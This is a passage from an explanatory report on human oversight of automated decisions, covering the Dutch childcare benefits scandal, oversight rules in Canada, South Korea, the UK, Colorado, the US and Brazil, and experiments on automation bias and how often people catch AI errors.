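The procedure should also specify what happens until a disagreement is resolved. For the hiring program, the safe choice is to hold the disputed letters. A hospital might instead need to continue the existing treatment until a senior doctor decides.

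### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. This review failed to protect many families. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

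An official therefore knew that a file was supposed to be risky, but she couldn't tell whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's passport, so she couldn't discount the factor responsible. The score may also have made ordinary gaps in the paperwork look suspicious. In its guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" influences a reviewer's judgement in this way. Epistemic access was the most clearly missing of the four conditions.

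The same authority found in 2020 that the benefits office's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The office had reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, and the courts had upheld this practice for years. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

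Better review of the model's flags would have prevented only some of this harm. The office also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, so many victims were investigated regardless of any risk score. And an official who understood the score perfectly would still have worked under the rule that made parents owe thousands of euros over a missing signature.

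In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if it directs cases to meaningful human review (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). They must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and then reassess it periodically. The advice also allows consequences for the person only after the human review, according to a government answer to parliament about tools at the tax, benefits and customs services (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

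Manual review was already part of the process in the childcare case, which shows that the last condition guarantees little by itself. A more practical safeguard, included in the authority's 2025 draft, is to mix randomly chosen cases in with the flagged ones. It would work best if officials couldn't tell which were which. If they then found errors in 12 of 100 flagged files and 11 of 100 random ones, the office would have good reason to doubt that the model was detecting fraud at all. The drawback is that some families would face a check that nothing in their application had prompted.

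## How frameworks outside the EU write the requirement

In Canada, a government department fills in a questionnaire, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision. South Korea's law lists sensitive areas in which businesses must supervise their AI, and Colorado's law lets people ask for human review after a decision goes against them. These frameworks differ in what triggers the duty, who bears it, what the overseer must be able to do and whether compliance is mandatory.

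### Canada's scoring system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a work permit. About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or private companies.

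A department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on the results. The guide covers software that only gives the officer a score or a summary, and specifically includes tools that screen CVs for government jobs. It excludes software that applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, and software that automates calculations. The directive would probably have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though an agency might have tried to classify it as automated calculation, because treating an annual average as proof of fortnightly income replaced an officer's judgement about evidence.

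The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
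| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact questions cover, among other things, whether a decision's effects are reversible and how long they could last. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives options for duration that run from "brief" to "perpetual". The system's level depends on the department's points as a percentage of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV everything above.

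Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a department's CV-screening tool has 92 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. The tool stays there if the department earns 61 mitigation points, but 62 is enough to meet the threshold, which lowers the risk score to 78.2 points, or 46%, and moves the tool to Level II.

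Under the directive's 2023 text, that one point decides whether a person has to be involved. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. The mitigation questions include whether the department logs overrides and trains staff about automation bias. A department could therefore earn the last point it needs by preparing officers to review decisions, which would remove the requirement that an officer make the final one.

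Because of the weighting, a system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it at Level II, even if its decisions were irreversible. It would need about 26 more points from the other areas before a human had to make the final decision. Such an extreme case is unlikely, because real systems that affect people this severely usually use personal data and score points for that. Still, the data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions, so the score measures more than the severity of harm.

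The tool also includes an instruction to "select the lowest score option" when a department doesn't know an answer, so on risk questions, ignorance lowers the score. A department that has never considered how long a wrongful refusal affects people could end up at a lower level than one that has found that the effects last for years. Departments must publish their results, which gives outsiders a chance to notice this problem.

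### What each level requires

The 2023 text also ties other safeguards to the level.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
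| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A Level IV system needs a human decision-maker and the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The directive assigns its duties to a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, which makes it harder for a department to blame its software supplier. The supplier has no duties under the directive, but a department that buys proprietary software must secure the government's right to access and test it.

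The requirement that a human make the final decision is easy to check but sets few conditions on how the person decides, so an officer who signs every refusal without reading it still complies. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, addressed part of this problem. It kept the distinction between Levels II and III, but at the higher levels people would also have to review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override decisions. Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find faults.

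The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening senior officials' accountability and improving testing and monitoring. The extent of human involvement still rises with the impact level, according to the assessment tool's page, updated in May 2026.

The directive is an internal government rule that binds departments. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to impose any consequence available under Canada's Financial Administration Act. A department can apply, with reasons, to an internal review board for an exception to a requirement.

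### South Korea's duty on businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and a government agency published guidelines on high-impact AI the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. "High-impact" is the Korean counterpart of "high-risk". The Act lists areas such as hiring, loan assessment and medical devices. It also lists the assessment of school pupils and lets the government add areas by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

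Article 34 requires businesses to ensure "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, as a comparison by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2025) words it. They must also plan how to manage risks, explain results and protect users. Unlike the EU's rules, the article doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do, so a company could satisfy the wording by having a doctor approve every dose or by having an engineer read a monthly report.

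The duty falls on businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI offers such a service to its customers. It is less clear whether the duty covers a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI, because the chain sells groceries and uses the program only for its own hiring. The company that provides the program clearly has a duty to ensure supervision, even though the chain's staff would do the supervising.

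In South Korea, a business that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the government. The Asia Business Daily reported that, under the draft decree the science ministry announced in November 2025, officials would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the threat to fundamental rights, and reply within 30 days. EU providers, by contrast, classify their own systems and learn only later whether a regulator agrees. The draft would also require businesses to publish their main supervision measures, except for trade secrets, so customers could compare suppliers' arrangements.

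### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22 of the GDPR, which had generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Companies may make significant decisions this way in most cases, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British supermarket can therefore let a program reject job applicants by itself if it provides these four safeguards.

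Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". The Act requires companies to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. In a hiring example from the ICO, the data protection regulator, a recruiter reviews every applicant's score and answers, has other information such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

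The ICO adds that a company must involve a person for every candidate, including those with low scores. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 files. The program alone has rejected the other 950. An employer could easily overlook this, because a person has reviewed everyone it interviews.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers and Partners, it concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and so didn't know that they owed applicants the safeguards. Findings from 30 employers don't establish how common the mistake is across the UK, but in a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the test for solely automated decisions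 inconsistently.

### Colorado's review on request

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad bipartisan support. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

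Colorado's 2024 act regulated high-risk AI systems and required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops that duty. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. If such a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer a chance to request "meaningful human review" or reconsideration. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the deployer owes this review only if providing it is commercially reasonable.

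A supermarket chain that rejects 10,000 applicants a month might be able to call a review unreasonable, while a hospital that refuses one patient a month hardly could. But the chain's size also means that a fault in its program harms more people. Much depends on the state attorney general, who must write detailed rules before the law takes effect and is the only one who can enforce it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticises the law for exempting many industries likely to use these tools. It also objects that individuals can't sue under the law, which leaves an applicant whose request goes unanswered to complain to the attorney general.

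### US federal agencies and Brazil

The White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules apply when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They must also give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

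"Principal basis" is a narrower trigger than Canada's, which covers any score or summary that an officer sees. An agency that treats a fraud score as one of several factors could argue that the memorandum doesn't apply, even if the score usually determines the outcome. The memorandum is also easier to change than a statute. It replaced a more detailed memorandum that the previous administration had issued a year earlier.

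Brazil's AI bill, number 2338/2023, would combine several of these approaches. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also has to approve it. The Senate's text requires human supervision of high-risk systems and gives the people affected a right to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A developer could cite the state of the technology to argue that nobody can usefully review an output that nobody can explain, even though applicants most need review of such outputs.

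| Instrument | Trigger | Who bears the duty | What the person must be able to do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Score at Level III or IV | Federal department | Make the final decision | Yes, inside government |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use in a high-impact area | Business providing the AI or a service using it | Manage and supervise | Yes |
| UK's 2025 Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Organisation responsible for the decision | Intervene when the affected person asks | Yes |
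| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that a tool materially influenced | Deployer | Review or reconsider on request, if commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agency | Oversee and intervene | Yes, inside government |
| Brazil's bill | High-risk system | Developers and deployers | Supervise, and review on request | Only if enacted |

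### Voluntary and general instruments

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary for all AI systems, regardless of their risk. It recommends that an organisation define who oversees an AI system, document and assess the oversight process, and have a way to switch the system off. These recommendations can still gain legal force indirectly, for example if a customer writes them into a contract. Colorado's repealed 2024 act would have let companies cite compliance with the framework as part of a legal defence.

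ISO/IEC 42105 is an international standards project devoted entirely to human oversight of AI. It is meant as guidance, so it can help an engineer decide where to put a stop button but doesn't require anyone to install one.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. It requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" of AI. Each state decides what is adequate and whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them through other measures. A rejected job applicant would therefore depend on the resulting national law. An October 2025 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, is not binding but is more specific. It supports timely human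 review on request when an automated decision could significantly affect someone's fundamental rights, and oversight by people who are capable of monitoring the system.

General wording is useful because countries with very different legal systems can agree to it, whereas they would have struggled to agree on something as detailed as Canada's 169-point scale.

### Review before the decision or on appeal

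Canada requires human involvement before the decision at its higher levels, while Colorado's law provides for human review afterwards. Suppose a program rejects 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. If recruiters read every file before the letters go out and catch 30% of the errors, they prevent 60 wrongful rejections. If the company reviews files only on request, 10% of the wrongly rejected applicants ask, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they reverse 16.

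Review on appeal has the higher detection rate in this example because the applicant can point to the mistake, such as a misread certificate. Even so, it would save more people only if over 37.5% of those wrongly rejected appealed (0.30 ÷ 0.80). Few will appeal if they don't know that a program was involved or can't wait for an answer. However, if 10% of all rejected applicants appeal, the company reads 1,000 files instead of the 10,000 that advance review would require, and its recruiters can spend ten times as long on each.

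An appeal can still help a job applicant if the company hasn't filled the post, but the law should require review beforehand where nobody can undo the harm, as with a wrong insulin dose. A right to appeal is worth adding even then, because the first reviewer may have seen only the information the program used. Canada's directive requires review beforehand at its higher levels, and departments must also give people any recourse options available to them.

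### Fixed rules, flexible standards and the division of duties

Under a fixed rule such as Canada's, a department knows early on whether it must employ a human decision-maker, and an auditor can check whether it did. The weakness is that departments score themselves, and a single point at the threshold changes the duty. An officer who signs without reading would fail a flexible standard such as the UK's "meaningful human involvement" but satisfy Canada's 2023 wording. But the ICO's interviews suggest that employers can fail such a flexible standard without knowing it. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping the fixed trigger and describing what a real review includes, as Canada's 2024 proposal began to do.

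A law's choice of whom to bind also involves trade-offs. If South Korea's law leads a software company to build a better override, every customer benefits, including small firms with no expertise in AI. Colorado's law puts the duty to offer review on the deployer, who controls the staff's time but may be unable to inspect the program to see why it rejected someone. Canada's government deals with this by requiring access to proprietary software when it buys a system. A shop owner in Denver has far less bargaining power, which is a good reason for a law to place duties on both the developer and the deployer, as the EU's does.

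## How well people catch AI errors

All of these laws rely to some extent on a person who can tell when an AI system is wrong. In two medical experiments, people corrected between a fifth and two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers. In an experiment on hiring and lending, professionals ignored the AI's advice so often that they would have done better by always following it. Overseers can fail by accepting wrong outputs and by changing correct ones.

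### Four steps and two rates

To catch an error, the overseer has to notice the problem, judge it correctly, decide to act and act in time. Suppose the hiring program misreads an experienced shop manager's certificate and ranks her near the bottom. She gets a rejection letter whichever step fails, but the remedy depends on the step. A clearer screen might help the recruiter notice the certificate, but it won't help the recruiter change the ranking if their boss would prefer to leave it alone.

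The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong AI outputs that overseers catch and correct, and the false override rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the share of final decisions that are wrong is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Say the program gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. The recruiter corrects 40 of these, a detection rate of 40%, but she also wrongly changes 90 of the 900 correct results, a false override rate of 10%. That leaves 60 old errors and 90 new ones, a total of 150, compared with 100 if she had changed nothing. At the same detection rate, she would reduce the total only if she wrongly changed fewer than 40 correct results, a false override rate below about 4.4%.

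### Doctors and wrong AI answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly, compared with 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

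A second experiment from 2023, run from Peking University Third Hospital, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn cruciate ligaments in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read every scan once with the AI's diagnosis and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI.

The table gives the two rates for both experiments. The knee figures are calculated from the published breakdown of right and wrong answers.

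| Overseers | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 45.5% | 17.7% |
| Clinicians, knee scans | about 67% | under 1% |

If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main set of mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would, at their rates, get 38% of ratings wrong, so they would do better to accept every suggestion. The very experienced group would get 29% wrong, barely better than the suggestions alone.

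The knee clinicians did much better. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings, so clinicians using it were more accurate than either the AI or the clinicians alone. This result meets the standard of synergy, the most demanding of the three standards for effective oversight described earlier, and shows that it can be met at least in a task like this one.

Several differences might explain the gap between the two experiments. The knee clinicians could see each patient's medical history, while the AI worked from the scan. They had only four answers to choose from. The researchers had also shown them examples of the AI's mistakes, warned them not to rely on it completely, and displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis. Neither experiment tested which of these mattered.

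Even in the knee experiment, the AI's wrong answers did some harm. On the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time without it and 67% with it. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. These made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI's help. But the AI's correct diagnoses also led clinicians to correct 833 readings they had got wrong alone.

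Researchers count automation bias differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, counted it whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule, the knee experiment's count could rise from 132 to about 236, because in roughly 100 other readings the clinician was wrong both with and without the AI. The stricter count, which excludes those readings, is better evidence that the AI caused the mistake, but a missed error matters to the patient whatever its cause.

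The mammography experiment can't separate these causes. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a real product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

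Experience also made a difference in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings in each group, this doesn't establish that experts are immune to the AI's errors, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

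### Recruiters and lenders who ignored the AI

The main problem in the European Commission research centre's hiring and lending experiment, mentioned earlier, was that people relied too little on AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany in early 2023 to play applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also played a lending game in which they received 100 units of play money, invested it to get 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

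The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers gave 474 of them advice from a fair AI, 477 advice from a generic AI, and 460 no advice. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. For example, a recruiter earned more if the person she hired had solved more sums.

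Even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, the professionals followed it only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares their results with those the AI's choices would have produced.

| Group | Professionals' own choices | If they had always followed the AI |
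|---|---|---|
| Lenders, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 |
| Lenders, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 sums solved | 64.8 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 sums solved | 61.2 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance at picking applicants, and access to the AI did not improve their results. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later chose between and had no separate test group. The professionals were also predicting how fast strangers could add, so their experience with real applicants may not have helped them much.

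The results on discrimination are more relevant to the AI Act, which requires overseers to reduce risks to fundamental rights. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so they didn't have to spot this risk themselves. They still followed it as often as the fair AI and, according to the full report, rated it as no less fair. One reason they weren't put off may be that their pay depended only on performance, which the generic AI predicted better.

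Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap, and the generic AI made discrimination against Italians worse. According to the conference paper, the generic AI also turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, but the results chapter of the full report describes only a weaker preference for women.

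The overseers also had their own preferences. Before the task, 60% said they preferred German applicants, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people from their own country. Professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and neither AI consistently weakened this link. A recruiter who shares the AI's bias is unlikely to correct it, and one with a different bias may replace one kind of discrimination with another. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

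The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, which they never learned during the experiment. Without that feedback, people can't tell whether they or the AI was right. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but both requests are reasonable.

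### Averages across hundreds of experiments

The doctors in one experiment trusted AI too much and the recruiters in another trusted it too little, so it helps to look at many experiments together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

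On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. If recruiters' accuracy has a typical spread of ten percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface for both, illustrate this.

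| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. This explanation fits the results, but the meta-analysis didn't test it directly. If it is right, very accurate systems would be hard to oversee, because overseers would have to recognise the few errors of a system that is better at the task than they are.

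Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments had tested the AI by itself.

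AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages, so some individual entries probably contain errors. But the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis, even though the two share almost no studies. This analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it mostly reflects models older than the ones companies use today.

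Neither meta-analysis reports a detection rate, and a loss compared with the AI alone could come from missed errors, overrides of correct outputs, or both. The comparison is also demanding because an employer often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or the program would do better. But the averages contradict the common assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it more accurate.

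### What helps

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Jabbour and co-authors noted that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations despite little evidence that they reduced errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on performance, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this later result as exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

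A larger gain also doesn't mean that people catch more errors. Suppose the hiring program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 files. Without explanations, a recruiter corrects 50 of these mistakes but wrongly changes 180 correct rankings, which leaves 230 errors. Persuasive explanations make her agree with the program more often, so she corrects only 30 mistakes but wrongly changes only 45 correct rankings, which leaves 115 errors. The total number of errors halves even though her detection rate falls from 50% to 30%. An employer would want this improvement, but a regulator who relied on her to catch the program's mistakes would be worse off.

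*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative AI increases automation bias because its fluent text sounds more certain than the answer justifies. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

Showing people how confident the AI is seems an equally uncertain remedy. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from confidence displays either. The knee clinicians saw the AI's confidence with colour-coding, but they were less accurate with the AI's help than without it when its output was in a middle range.

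The Peking researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that this would reduce misled readings by 41.7%, but no clinician actually worked this way. The researchers substituted the answers clinicians had given without AI for those they had given with it. They also used the same readings to decide which diagnoses to hide, which tends to make an estimate too optimistic.

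Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that withholding certain AI predictions from clinicians can improve the joint performance of people and AI. They were concerned that AI can be less accurate for some groups of patients and that clinicians may follow it anyway. In hiring, the program could withhold the rank of a CV it had trouble reading, so the recruiter would have to read the file herself. But she might then assume that someone had checked all the rankings she does see.

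Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which the EU's data protection supervisor suggests for work that isn't urgent. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, suggests why this may not be enough. The trainees had already formed a judgement when they saw the AI's output. Some then changed their rating for a good reason, because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Deciding first at least leaves a record of the person's own view, which can be used to track how often the AI changes it and in which direction.

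The evidence on training is also limited. The knee clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes before they began, and they detected a high share of its errors, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row, much as recruiters would if their employer introduced a hiring program by showing them its ten best rankings. Professional experience helped in both the mammography and aneurysm studies, but it takes years to acquire.

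Holding people accountable for their decisions is the hardest remedy to assess. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that feeling accountable can reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment didn't test this. The recruiters and lenders in the Commission's experiment had money at stake and still chose no better than chance. Incentives can make people try harder, but effort is not enough if they can't tell good applicants from bad ones.

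Changing how people and AI divide the work may be more promising. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but it was based on four measurements and was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and with better results than either people or AI achieved alone, whichever was better. For example, the program could check whether applicants have the required licences while the recruiter alone judges their experience. She would then spend less time checking answers and more time on work that the program doesn't do.

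### The duty to enable awareness

The AI Act responds to these problems only by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argued in July 2025 that this neglects much of what causes the bias. The causes they list from psychological research include tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and the social environment. A recruiter who has 76 seconds per file may be aware of automation bias and still not have time to do anything except agree with the AI.

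Employers control several of these causes, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue that this wouldn't satisfy the Act, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and that providers must therefore take measures that make the bias less likely. They think employers plausibly have a similar duty under Article 26.

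The experiments support their doubts about notices. The warning in the Commission's experiment didn't make professionals any warier of the generic AI than of the fair one. People also seem to be poor judges of their own reliance on AI. The Peking researchers interviewed 20 of their clinicians, and none believed the AI had misled them. In the Commission's experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. An employer that asks its recruiters whether they trust the AI too much will therefore learn little from their answers.

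Laux and Ruschemeier also object that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Overseers can have the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. To be safe under Article 14, a provider might design its program to encourage recruiters to doubt its rankings. The employer and the applicants would then be worse off if recruiters changed sound rankings. The professionals in the Commission's experiment already ignored nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations, so another warning about over-reliance would have addressed the wrong problem.

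The duty is also hard to enforce. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the program. Researchers can identify the bias by comparing many decisions made with and without AI, but a court can't easily repeat a year of hiring without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for example, check timestamps to see how long each decision took.

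Sometimes it isn't clear what the right decision was. Suppose the provider treats a result as unfair if women's invitation rate is below 80% of men's. The program selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so women's rate is 75% of men's. The recruiter sees the figures, considers the selection fair and approves it. Under the provider's rule, she missed an error. But EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed percentages, so a court might agree with her. Nobody can calculate her detection rate until someone decides what counts as an error.

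Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally employers, would have to keep up with the evidence. This is more useful than a permanent list of approved remedies because the evidence changes. In 2024, for example, the best available evidence suggested that explanations made no difference, but the evidence is less clear now. However, the proposal would give a small company little certainty about what to do while researchers disagree. It would work better alongside a requirement to test oversight with the people who will do it.

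### From the laboratory to daily work

Experiments are good at showing causes because researchers know which answers are correct, can decide at random who gets the AI's advice, and can compare the same person's work with and without it. Workplace records rarely allow such comparisons. If recruiters agree with a program 95% of the time, for example, the program may be excellent or the recruiters may have stopped checking its recommendations.

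Predicting a particular workplace's detection rate from an experiment is much harder, partly because the cases differ. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists would be affected by a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer. In real screening, almost everyone is healthy. AI errors are also usually rarer at work than in experiments. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth image is often reminded to be careful, while a recruiter whose program is wrong once in 200 files may go for days without a reminder.

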